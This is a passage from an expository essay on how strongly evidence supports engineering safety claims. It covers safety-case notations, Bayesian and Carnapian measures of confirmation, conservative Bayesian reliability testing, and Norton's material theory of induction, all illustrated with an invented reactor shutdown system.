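# Judging how strongly evidence supports a safety claim: formal methods and tacit judgement

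## Safety arguments and why their steps fall short of proof

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear operators, railways, oil companies, armed forces and makers of medical devices all write them. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any critical property, including safety, security and reliability. The evidence in a safety case, such as test results, calculations and operating records, almost never proves that the system is safe, so somebody has to judge how strongly it supports that claim. Engineers and philosophers disagree about how much of that judgement a calculation could replace.

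### Who writes a safety case and who accepts it

Safety cases owe much of their present role to a change in British thinking about safety law. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The offshore oil industry still worked under an older permit system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases. The computer scientist John Rushby writes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that reportable accidents offshore had fallen by more than 75 per cent within a decade. The timing alone does not show that the written arguments caused the fall.

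In Britain's nuclear industry, the organisation with the legal duty to keep the plant safe is called the "dutyholder". According to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), from the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the dutyholder writes and owns the safety case to demonstrate how it achieves and maintains nuclear safety. ONR's inspectors then assess the case and decide whether it is adequate. ONR's accompanying guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, describes the dutyholder as the case's main user too, because the people who run and maintain the plant take their operating limits from it. In other industries, a customer or a board inside the company may accept the case. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, lists both alongside regulators and adds that a case should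 continue to inform decisions about changes, further evidence and retirement of the system.

The older alternative to a safety case is a list of things to do. Developers of the most critical airliner software work through 71 objectives in a guideline called DO-178C. The committee that wrote it presumably had reasons for thinking that the objectives together make software safe, but did not set them out in the document. Rushby grants that the list has worked extremely well, but he worries about new kinds of system, where past success is a weaker guide. In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and so must explain to the assessor why it is enough.

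### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

British nuclear engineers began writing out that explanation in the late 1970s, when the country was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. Existing safety cases were narratives, and the engineers had no good way to fit a computer into one, so they added an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. For years these arguments were still long stretches of prose. Three researchers who studied industrial cases in 1995 reported that they often found a convincing argument, but only after annotating and cross-referencing the text.

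The remedy was to use diagrams, for which two notations are common: Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. In both, a main claim, such as "the control system is acceptably safe to operate", sits at the top. Subclaims support it ("hazard 1 cannot occur", "hazard 2 occurs less than once in a million years"). These may have subclaims of their own, and the lowest subclaims rest directly on evidence, such as a test report.

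True subclaims do not automatically establish the claim above them. Rushby's example is an aeroplane that may be unsafe even though its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. The step from parts to whole holds only under certain conditions, for instance that the parts do not interfere with one another. In CAE, every step has a place for a side claim that states these conditions. In GSN, people may attach assumptions and justifications, but they may also draw an arrow straight from a goal to its subgoals without stating the reasoning. Two readers can then supply different reasons for the same arrow.

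Both notations derive from a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed in the 1950s. In one of his examples, the *data* are that a man called Peterson is a Swede, and the *claim* is that he is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. The *warrant*, that scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics, justifies the step from the data to the claim. *Backing* is whatever supports the warrant, such as figures on church membership. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the warrant would not apply, for instance that Peterson's parents were Catholic. The *qualifier*, here "almost certainly", marks how strong the claim is. Toulmin's parts correspond roughly to those of the two notations as follows.

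| Role in the argument | Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | claim | claim | goal |
| What it rests on | data | evidence or subclaims | solution (a reference to evidence) or supporting goals |
| Why that supports it | warrant | argument, with its side claim | strategy |
| Why the warrant is trustworthy | backing | justification written into the argument | justification |
| When the step lapses | rebuttal | failure of the side claim | failure of an assumption |
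| How strong the step is | qualifier | usually nothing | usually nothing |

The last row matters most for judging support. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an arrow between goals in GSN to mean that the supporting goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the goal above. An arrow cannot mean "probably sufficient". The standard also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth. Rushby thinks that any case with less than conclusive steps should bring the qualifier back. He also considers Toulmin's influence unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind disputes, in ethics or aesthetics for example, where people may not share premises, and he gave up the separation between an argument's form and its subject matter. Rushby thinks engineers can keep that separation because their doubts are about the world and don't require a new notion of logic.

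### Deductive, inductive and abductive steps

A deductive step is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Suppose a safety system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and runs three stages in sequence, which take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds (the figures are Rushby's). Together the stages take at most 9 milliseconds. Given the side claim that passing data between them adds at most 1 millisecond, the system meets its limit, and no further fact could change that conclusion while the premises are true. The deduction does not establish the premises, so somebody still has to find out, for example, whether the second stage never takes more than 4 milliseconds.

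An inductive step makes its conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it. (Mathematical induction, despite its name, is deductive.) If 200 pressure-relief valves from one batch all open correctly on a test bench, that is a good reason to expect the valve on the boiler to open too, although it may have corroded since.

In an abductive step, an assessor accepts a claim because it would best explain the evidence. For example, suppose a safety system responded late once during commissioning, and the delay never came back after engineers replaced a timer card. They conclude that the card was faulty, since that would explain what they saw. But the delay might equally have come from a rare coincidence of signals in the software that has not happened again. Rushby, like many engineers, calls every step that falls short of deduction "inductive", but abduction deserves its own name because it goes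 wrong in a different way. Testing more valves on the bench would strengthen the induction, whereas more months without a late response might do little to support the theory about the card if the rival explanation also predicts them.

### A shutdown system that should fail at most once in 1,000 demands

Consider a computer-based system that monitors a reactor and shuts it down when temperature or pressure passes a limit. Each occasion that calls for a shutdown is a "demand". The dutyholder claims that the system will fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and offers the following evidence:

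- about 4,600 simulated demands, with no failure;
- a static analysis, in which an independent team examined the program code without running it and found no departure from the specification;
- the developer's record, meaning a well-documented development process and earlier systems that have never failed dangerously in service.

The example is invented, but its structure follows British practice. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the regulator ONR says that such systems are usually too complex for traditional reliability assessment, and asks instead for two "legs": excellence in how the developer produced the system, and independent checks on the finished product. Without a robust justification, ONR wants claims for a computer-based system limited to about 3 failures in 10 demands. It regards 1 in 10,000 as the best that anyone can currently justify for a single system. A claim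 of 1 in 1,000 is well within that limit, but far stronger than ONR would accept without a robust justification.

The number of tests comes from a short calculation. If a system fails on a proportion p of demands, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it survives n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 4,600 that is about 0.01. A system that only just missed its target would therefore get through the whole series about once in a hundred attempts. (ONR gives the figure for a claim ten times as strong, which is of the order of 46,000 tests.)

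All of this evidence could be accurate and the claim could still be false. The calculation already allows for the tests succeeding by luck. The larger worry is that it treats the simulated demands as a fair sample of real ones. ONR makes statistical testing conditional on knowing how the system will be used and what sudden changes in the plant it will meet. If the simulator feeds the computer clean signals but a real pipe break produces noisy ones, the 4,600 successes came from a situation that the reactor will never be in.

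The static analysis compares the code with the specification, so it does not catch errors in the specification itself. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to wrong requirements, but none to software that departed from its requirements. A finding that the program can never divide by zero supports the safety claim, but no accepted rule determines how far it supports a figure of "1 in 1,000". ONR cites an international standard that treats software reliability as usually a qualitative measure, and ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on this kind of analysis, with statistics in support.

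The developer's record is weaker evidence than it seems if real demands are rare. Suppose its earlier systems have handled 30 demands in total without a failure. Systems that failed on 1 demand in 100, ten times the claimed rate, would still have about a three in four chance of doing the same. The new system may also be larger than the earlier ones or built by different people.

The items of evidence are also not independent, because they all rely on the same specification. The testers used it to decide what counted as a correct response, the analysts checked the code against it, and the developer followed a careful process to meet it. If the specification gives a wrong temperature limit for some rare operating state, none of the evidence will reveal the error. An assessor who counts each item as an independent reason will therefore overrate the evidence as a whole. ONR accepts that more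 strength in one leg can reduce what it asks of the other, provided that both are sound, but it publishes no rule for how much. It tells inspectors that the scope and rigour of the evidence will require judgement.

One response is to add side claims, such as that the simulated demands match real ones or that the specification is correct. Each side claim closes a gap in the reasoning but needs its own evidence.

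### Support, confidence and the decision to act

People who disagree about a case like this are often answering different questions. One of these questions is how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which here means how the tests, the analysis and the record bear on it, leaving aside how credible it was beforehand.

Another question is how confident an assessor should be in a claim once all the evidence is in. Suppose two shutdown systems have passed the same 4,600 tests, but one has a few hundred lines of code and the other has a hundred thousand. The tests might support the claim equally well for both, but an assessor could still reasonably be more confident in the small one, because its claim was more credible before testing. Statisticians use "confidence" differently, which causes a good deal of trouble. They would say the tests demonstrate the claim "to 99 per cent confidence",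 meaning that a system worse than the claim would pass them at most about once in a hundred times. This does not mean that the claim has a 99 per cent chance of being true, which also depends on how confident the assessor was beforehand and whether the simulated demands were realistic.

An assessor also has to judge whether the confidence is enough to act on. Where the most important safety functions need more than one system and one of them relies on a computer, ONR asks for another that does not. An assessor who would let the reactor run with that second system in place might refuse without it, even with the same evidence and the same confidence in the computer, because the consequences of being wrong would be worse. Deciding how much confidence is enough, given those consequences, may require value judgements as well as facts.

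The dispute between formalisation and tacit judgement affects all of these questions, but it is sharpest over how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Those who want to formalise hold that an assessor's sense of this strength can be written out as probabilities or explicit conditions. They think it should be, because people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and an unwritten judgement is hard for anyone else to check. Their opponents answer that every such scheme needs inputs, such as how realistic the tests were or how much weight to give an analysis that found no problems, and that trained assessors supply these from experience they cannot fully state as rules. Rushby leans towards the formal side, but he conceded that there was no generally accepted method for grading an inductive argument, so evaluating a safety case was "very much a matter of judgement". He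 proposed making the upper steps deductive and confining the doubt to the evidence at the bottom, and he and Robin Bloomfield later developed this idea into a method called Assurance 2.0. A defender of tacit judgement can accept every deductive step in such a case and still ask who decided that the evidence at the bottom was good enough, and how they decided it.

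## The view that support is a probability

Many philosophers, statisticians and engineers hold that confidence in a claim should be a probability, and that an assessor can use probabilities to work out how strongly evidence supports it. Most of them are Bayesians, who think that new evidence should change a person's confidence according to Bayes' rule. If they are right, the assessor of the shutdown system could write down a few numbers, and anyone who disagreed with her conclusion could point to the number they would change.

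### Why confidence should obey the rules of probability

Suppose the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target is 0.7, and her confidence that it does not is 0.4. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s explained what is wrong with this by treating confidence as the price of a bet. A ticket that pays £1 if the system meets the target is worth 70p to her, and a ticket that pays £1 if it misses is worth 40p. She would therefore pay £1.10 for the pair and collect £1 whatever happened. A person is open to a sure loss like this if and only if their numbers break the rules of probability. The argument applies even if the assessor never bets, because the sure loss shows that her two numbers put inconsistent values on the same thing.

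In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that needs no bets. If the assessor replaces 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1, her numbers move closer to the truth whether or not the system meets its target. (Taking squared errors, the total falls from 0.25 to 0.245 if it does and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it doesn't.)

Bayes' rule adds evidence to the picture. Before the evidence E comes in, the assessor has some confidence P(C) in the claim C, which is her *prior*. She also has a view of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, P(E | C), and if it were false, P(E | not-C). The confidence she should have afterwards, her *posterior*, is

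P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E),

where P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not-C) × P(not-C). The betting argument extends to this rule, since somebody who plans to revise her confidence in any other way is open to a sure loss on bets that she makes partly before and partly after the evidence arrives.

Numbers also have practical advantages. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that the people deciding on the Bay of Pigs invasion had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to its failure. Explicit probabilities would have exposed the difference. They also allow a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes one input to see whether the conclusion changes. But Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle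 Challenger, engineers expressed in words their serious worries about the seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

Coherence is a weak requirement. An assessor who is 0.999 confident in the claim and 0.001 confident in its negation is coherent even if she has never seen the system, because the rules of probability constrain how her probabilities relate to one another, not which ones she should start with.

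### Carnap's attempt to make support a matter of logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), tried to supply the starting point. He separated two meanings of "probability". One is a frequency in the long run, which people find out by observation. The other is a logical relation between two sentences, the degree to which the evidence e confirms the hypothesis h. Deductive logic covers the case where h is true in every possible situation in which e is true. Carnap wanted to measure the cases in between, where h is true in, say, three quarters of those situations:

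c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

Here m measures the share of the possibilities that a sentence covers, so the degree of support depends on how one weights the possibilities.

Three relief valves, a, b and c, can each open on demand or stick, so there are eight possible states. One way to weigh these states is equally, at 1/8 each. Once a and b have opened, only two states remain, one where c opens and one where it sticks. The measure built on these weights, c†, therefore gives a probability of 1/2 that c will open. It would still give 1/2 after a hundred successes or a hundred failures. Carnap rejected this measure because, under it, past experience would never influence what anyone expected.

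His preferred measure, c*, gives equal weight to each possible *number* of valves that open, then divides each number's weight among the states in which that many valves open.

| Valves that open | Number of states | Weight of each state for c† | Weight of each state for c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With these weights, the state where all three valves open has weight 1/4, and the state where only a and b open has weight 1/12. The probability that c opens, given that a and b open, is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/4 + 1/12, which is 3/4. Uniform states weigh more than mixed ones, so using c* means expecting from the start that the valves will resemble one another.

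Carnap thought there were compelling reasons to treat the valves alike, so that swapping the names of b and c should make no difference. He admitted that he had no comparable reason for giving each number of openings the same weight, and that only the consequences of c* could justify it. In 1952 he published a whole family of measures. If n things have been observed, s of them had the property in question and each could have had any of k alternative properties, the probability that the next one has it is

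(s + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ works like a count of imaginary earlier observations, spread evenly over the alternatives. For the valves, k is 2. Setting λ = 2 gives c*, and the probability that the third valve will open is 3/4. As λ grows without limit, this probability approaches the 1/2 given by c†. Setting λ = 0 makes it 1, even though only two valves have been observed to open.

The choice of λ affects the estimate for the shutdown system. After 4,600 demands without a failure, λ = 2 puts the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,602. With λ = 20, it is 1 in 462, more than twice the claimed 1 in 1,000. Carnap conceded that no value of λ is best before experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, recounts that he compared choosing an inductive method to replacing an unsatisfactory saw or car, though he later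 wanted a more principled choice.

Treating alternatives as equally probable when nothing favours one over another can give conflicting results, depending on how the alternatives are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If every length is equally probable, half the cubes have sides under 6 inches. Those cubes have faces of under a quarter of a square foot, and if every *area* is equally probable, only a quarter of the cubes are that small. The same problem arises with the shutdown system. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally probable gives the claim that the system's is below 1 in 1,000 a prior of 0.001. If she spreads her confidence evenly over the powers of ten between 1 and one in a million, the prior is 0.5. Carnap gave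 up the general principle for this sort of reason, and relied on symmetry only after someone had fixed a language for describing the world.

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that these probabilities depend heavily on the choice of language. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. If "grue" is one of the basic words of the language, Carnap's formula gives a high probability that the first emerald examined after that date will be grue, and therefore blue. The same problem can arise in engineering. Suppose a system "grocks" a demand if the demand is simulated and the system responds correctly, or if the demand is real and the system fails. The shutdown system has grocked all 4,600 demands so far. If "grocks" is a basic word, c* gives a probability of 4,601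 in 4,602 that the system will grock the next demand, which is real, and therefore fail.

Nobody would accept this conclusion, but the two arguments have the same form. Carnap answered that degrees of confirmation are always relative to a language, and that which language to use is a separate question. His reply is consistent, but it means that logic alone cannot determine how strongly evidence supports a claim. An engineer who thinks that "responds correctly" describes a real regularity and "grocks" does not is relying on what she knows about computers.

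### Subjective priors and the charge of arbitrariness

Carnap kept widening the class of measures he considered adequate, and his student Richard Jeffrey took the last step and allowed any prior that obeys the rules of probability. Engineers who use Bayesian methods have mostly followed Jeffrey. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a number attached to a claim in an assurance case as an assessor's subjective judgement, preferably one that several people have agreed on. Critics object that people who may choose any prior can reach any conclusion.

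The usual reply is that evidence makes people converge. Two assessors who start with different priors but agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis will normally end up close together, if neither has ruled anything out. This is less reassuring in safety work than elsewhere. As failure-free demands accumulate, the assessor with λ = 2 and the assessor with λ = 20 both approach a failure probability of zero, but the second assessor's figure stays about ten times the first's however long testing continues. A factor of ten can decide a safety argument that depends on whether a very small probability is small enough.

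A different reply accepts that support is relative. *Inductive Logic*, a survey article with the same title as the Stanford supplement, proposes defining the support that premises give a conclusion relative to a stated probability model. It compares this with the speed of an object, which physicists can determine objectively once they have chosen a frame of reference. The comparison shows that support can be relative without being subjective. It is less useful to a regulator, who has to choose the model as well as calculate within it.

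Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, argues that most of the common objections to Carnap are spurious and that none is fundamental. Anyone who wants to do without priors must also still make assumptions, because every method of learning from experience works well in some possible worlds and badly in others. An inspector who trusts 4,600 simulated demands has assumed something about how the future will resemble them, whether or not she writes it down as a prior.

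### Measuring support apart from confidence

A high posterior does not show that the evidence raised the probability of the claim. *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a man who has been taking birth control pills for a year. Given this evidence, the probability that he is not pregnant is very high, but it would be just as high without the evidence. Carnap at first identified support with the posterior, and did not acknowledge the appeal of requiring evidence to *raise* the claim's probability until 1962, after criticism from Karl Popper.

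Confirmation measures are formulas for how much the evidence changes things. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss about half a dozen, of which these are the simplest:

- the difference measure, P(C | E) − P(C);
- the ratio measure, P(C | E) / P(C);
- the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not-C), which the statistician I. J. Good used in wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing.

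People usually take the logarithm of the two ratios, so that irrelevant evidence scores zero and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

Suppose that E is a clean report from a static analysis and C is the claim that the program has no dangerous fault. The assessors agree that a sound program would get a clean report with probability 0.95 and a faulty one with probability 0.2. One has a prior of 0.5, so her posterior is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Another, who knows the developer well, has a prior of 0.95 and a posterior of about 0.99.

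| | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Difference | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Ratio | 1.65 | 1.04 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 4.75 |

By the difference measure, the report supports the claim about eight times as strongly for the first assessor as for the second. By the likelihood ratio, it supports the claim equally for both, because each assessor multiplies her prior odds by 4.75. The first moves from 1:1 to 4.75:1, and the second from 19:1 to about 90:1. An inspector who worries about the chance of a dangerous fault might think the report did more for the second assessor, because her doubt fell by a larger factor, from 5 per cent to 1.1 per cent, while the first assessor's fell from 50 per cent to 17 per cent.

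The likelihood ratio best fits the idea that support is the bearing of the evidence on a claim, regardless of how credible the claim already was. *Inductive Logic* also favours it, but for a different reason. It requires, among other things, that evidence which entails a claim always receive the maximum score. The difference measure fails this test, because a proof of something already 95 per cent probable can raise its probability by only 0.05. Of the measures philosophers have proposed, only those that rank cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio pass. Bloomfield and Rushby are less strict about the choice of measure. They expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong, and see value in asking assessors for several measures because each requires a different judgement.

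Even the likelihood ratio depends partly on priors, because a program can be faulty in many ways. Suppose the analysis would pass 90 per cent of programs with a subtle fault and 10 per cent of programs with a crude one. The figure of 0.2 is then right only if the assessor thinks there is a one in eight chance that a faulty program's fault is subtle. If she thinks the chance is one in two, the figure is 0.5 and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 1.9.

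The formulas are useful for deciding what evidence to look for. If the developer already has evidence E₁, a second item E₂ multiplies the probability of the claim C by P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁). After 4,600 successful tests, one more success is almost certain whether or not the claim is true, so this ratio is close to 1. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developer should look for evidence that would be surprising unless the claim were true, such as a clean result from a quite different method.

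They also repeat an example from Good which shows that whether an observation supports a claim depends on what else might be true. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so the observation is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black, even though it appears to support it.

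### How much evidence there is

None of these measures captures the *weight* of an argument, which John Maynard Keynes distinguished from the probability of its conclusion in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Weight is roughly how much relevant evidence the argument takes into account. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Suppose nobody has tested any valve from one batch, and that in another batch 50 out of 100 have opened. Carnap's c* gives 1/2 for the next valve in both cases. But one more success would raise the figure for the untested batch to 2/3, and for the other only to 52/103, or about 0.505. Bayesians can therefore represent weight as how firmly a probability holds its place when more evidence arrives, although it takes a whole prior distribution to do so and a single number will not show it. Keynes thought it plausible that weight should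 affect decisions, but did not find a rule for how. He also thought that some probabilities have no numerical value and that people can at best compare them. (The name causes confusion. Good used "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and Bloomfield and Rushby attach Keynes's name to the logarithm of the ratio measure, which is a different idea from his weight.)

### The calculation behind 4,600 tests

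The testing evidence for the shutdown system is where the probabilistic view should do best, because the tests produce countable results. The developer needs enough of them for a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 to survive the whole series only 1 time in 100. Setting 0.999ⁿ equal to 0.01 gives

n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and realistic, that the proportion of failures, p, stays the same throughout, and that the testers would recognise every failure. It uses no prior, so its 99 per cent is not a posterior probability. If the assessor starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable, Bayes' rule also gives her a posterior of 99 per cent after 4,600 successes. That prior is odd for a carefully built safety system, because it includes a 50 per cent chance that the system fails on most demands.

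Few assessors could write down a complete prior for p that they really believed. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires an assessor to state only the few beliefs that she can defend. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the result least favourable to the system.

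The results depend heavily on which beliefs an assessor can defend. Suppose she can defend only the belief that she is 95 per cent sure the system's probability of failing a test is at most 0.001. The least favourable prior consistent with that belief puts 95 per cent on systems that just meet the target and 5 per cent on systems that narrowly miss it. Both pass the tests almost equally often, so after 4,600 successes she is still only 95 per cent sure.

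Suppose instead that she has studied the design and is 95 per cent sure that the software contains no fault that could ever make it fail on demand. The least favourable prior again puts the other 5 per cent just on the wrong side of the target. But a faultless system always passes, while one that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 survives 1,650 tests only about 19 per cent of the time. After that many successes, her doubt has fallen from 0.05 to

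(0.05 × 0.19) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.19) ≈ 0.01.

She has reached 99 per cent with about 1,650 tests instead of 4,600. If she had been only 10 per cent sure that the software was faultless, all 4,600 tests would have brought her to about 92 per cent. The method keeps her from claiming more than her stated beliefs and the tests warrant, but she could still be wrong about the 95 per cent.

Researchers have been extending the method to the other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) drops the requirement that tests be independent. One success may make the next more probable, for instance when a simulator runs a series of similar pipe breaks. Salako warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Conservative Software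 Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future, which is often what an operator most wants to know.

A prior based on an earlier version of a product can be misleading. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which is about automated driving, points out that even a small software change can greatly alter how a system behaves, so what engineers learned about the old version may no longer apply. It concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving on real roads.

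### Where testing runs out

For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. Rules for commercial aircraft require that no failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be expected in the entire life of all aeroplanes of one type. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) translates this into at most about one such failure in a billion hours. A requirement of this kind prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to ask what testing could establish. Their result, in the form that Bloomfield and Rushby use, is that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for the same time again without failing.

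Carnap's c* gives the same figure. After n successes, the probability that the next n trials all succeed is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is close to a half when n is large. So even a probability of about a half that a system will run for a billion hours without failure would take a billion failure-free hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century, and if engineers found and corrected a fault during testing, they would have a new system to test.

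Yet airliners fly with software in critical roles and have a very good record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this by saying that engineers never test "in the absence of other information". They start with strong confidence that the software has no critical faults. If they are 95 per cent sure of this and then see n hours without a failure, conservative Bayesian inference implies that another 10n hours will probably pass without one. Initially, the authorities also need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, not for the whole life of the fleet. They can then add that experience to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate.

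Nearly all of this assurance exists before testing starts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the software has no critical faults is already at least 95 per cent sure that it will never suffer a critical failure. After n hours without one, the worst-case probability of no critical failure in the next 10n hours rises to about 96 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the initial confidence needs its own justification, which they look for in formal proofs that the program meets its specification and in reasons to trust the specification, the methods and the tools. These are good reasons for confidence in the software, but the assessors have to supply the figure of 95 per cent themselves.

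## The view that support depends on local facts and on explanation

An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of a program before testing it presumably bases that confidence mostly on facts about the program, its authors and their tools. Some philosophers think that such facts make an inductive step good or bad, and that no general formula could replace them. Others keep one general rule, which is to accept the claim that would best explain the evidence.

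### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two arguments of the same form. One is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists rely on the first kind of argument after measuring a few samples, but nobody should rely on the second. This is because bismuth is an element, and samples of one element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whose physical properties can differ.

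Someone who believes in universal rules might restrict the rule to, for example, things of a uniform kind. Norton replies that nobody can explain in general what "uniform" means here without mentioning facts about particular substances or defining it as whatever the rule works for. (The same problem arises with Goodman's "grue" when people try to say which properties are natural.) Norton concludes that what justifies an induction is always some fact about its subject, which he calls a "material postulate". Because such facts hold only in particular domains, his slogan is that "all induction is local". The conclusion about bismuth is still not certain, because some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.

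Copies of a program are alike in the way samples of bismuth are, so if one copy responds correctly to a sequence of inputs, another on the same hardware should too. But one program's responses to different inputs can vary as samples of wax do. A correct response at 300 °C may be weak evidence of a correct response at 301 °C, because the program may contain an instruction that applies only above 300. Facts about steel ensure that a beam that holds 10 tonnes will also hold 9, but there is no similar fact about programs in general. On Norton's view, then, the 4,600 successful tests of the shutdown system justify a prediction only together with facts about how this program treats its inputs and how the simulator selected them.

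Norton applies the same reasoning to Bayesian methods. He accepts probabilities where the facts supply them, as when the genes of two parents give a son a one in two chance of being colour-blind. Elsewhere, almost nothing follows from the formulas until someone supplies probabilities, and these depend on facts about the subject, as in Good's example of the black raven.

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, gives a case where the facts supply no probabilities. A small mass rests on top of a frictionless dome of a special shape. Newton's equations allow it to stay there for ever, or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, and they give no probability for any of these futures. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the starting times has to add something that the physics does not contain, such as a typical waiting time. Norton thinks that the evidence here supports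 only the verdicts "necessary", "possible" and "impossible". The dome is an idealisation, but a safety assessor can be in a similar position. She may know that a specification could contain an error without knowing any fact that would make the probability 1 per cent rather than 10 per cent. A Bayesian will say that she can still have a degree of confidence. Norton's example raises the question of whether that number would reflect the strength of the evidence or only her own state of mind.

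Norton's theory has a practical benefit, because engineers can investigate a doubt about a fact, whereas it is hard to know how to reduce a doubt about a general rule such as "what has worked will go on working". The side claims of a safety case give engineers such facts to investigate. For example, an engineer who doubts that simulated demands match real ones can compare the simulator's signals with recordings from the plant. In the extreme case, the conclusion follows deductively from the fact and the evidence together. Norton adds that the risk remains even then, because people took it when they accepted the fact.

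### Where the supporting facts come from

Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element share their properties, so on Norton's account they needed an earlier fact to justify that induction, and another before that. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, doubts that this series could have begun, because people who had not yet learned anything by induction knew only their observations and what followed from these by deduction. None of this seems general enough to justify a first induction.

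Kelly agrees that much inductive reasoning is local. For example, people trust the *Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what they know about newspapers. But he suspects that more general norms underlie this reasoning, and points to cases where scientists with almost no theory to go on were still right to expect a pattern to continue.

Kelly's objection assumes that a fact can justify an induction only if somebody already knows it. Norton had written this too, but also that the facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. Kelly has good reason to hold Norton to the stricter requirement that the facts be known. If unknown facts were enough, a believer in universal rules could equally say that the world happens to suit those rules. An inspector also needs the stricter requirement, because a fact that nobody has established is no use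 in a safety case.

Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, argues that Norton's local inductions must involve general principles if they are any good, and that these principles need support too. He prefers a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists propose a hypothesis, deduce what they should observe if it is true, and check whether they observe it. Norton objects that the simple form of this method supports too much. For example, Euclid's geometry entails that the angles of a given triangle add up to 180 degrees, but so does Euclid's geometry combined with Freudian psychology, so measuring the triangle would support Freudian psychology. To prevent this, one has to say which parts of a theory bear on which others, and Norton thinks that only facts about the subject can settle that.

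*A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (Norton, 2009) gives several replies to the regress objection. One is that tracing the reasons back is ordinary science. For example, samples of an element behave alike because they consist of the same atoms arranged in the same way, and chemists and physicists can explain how they found that out. Someone who relies on a universal rule has to justify it by another rule, and that rule by a third, but nobody does this. Norton also denies that people ever had observations without general knowledge. Even reporting that a ball is red requires knowing a good deal about shapes and colours.

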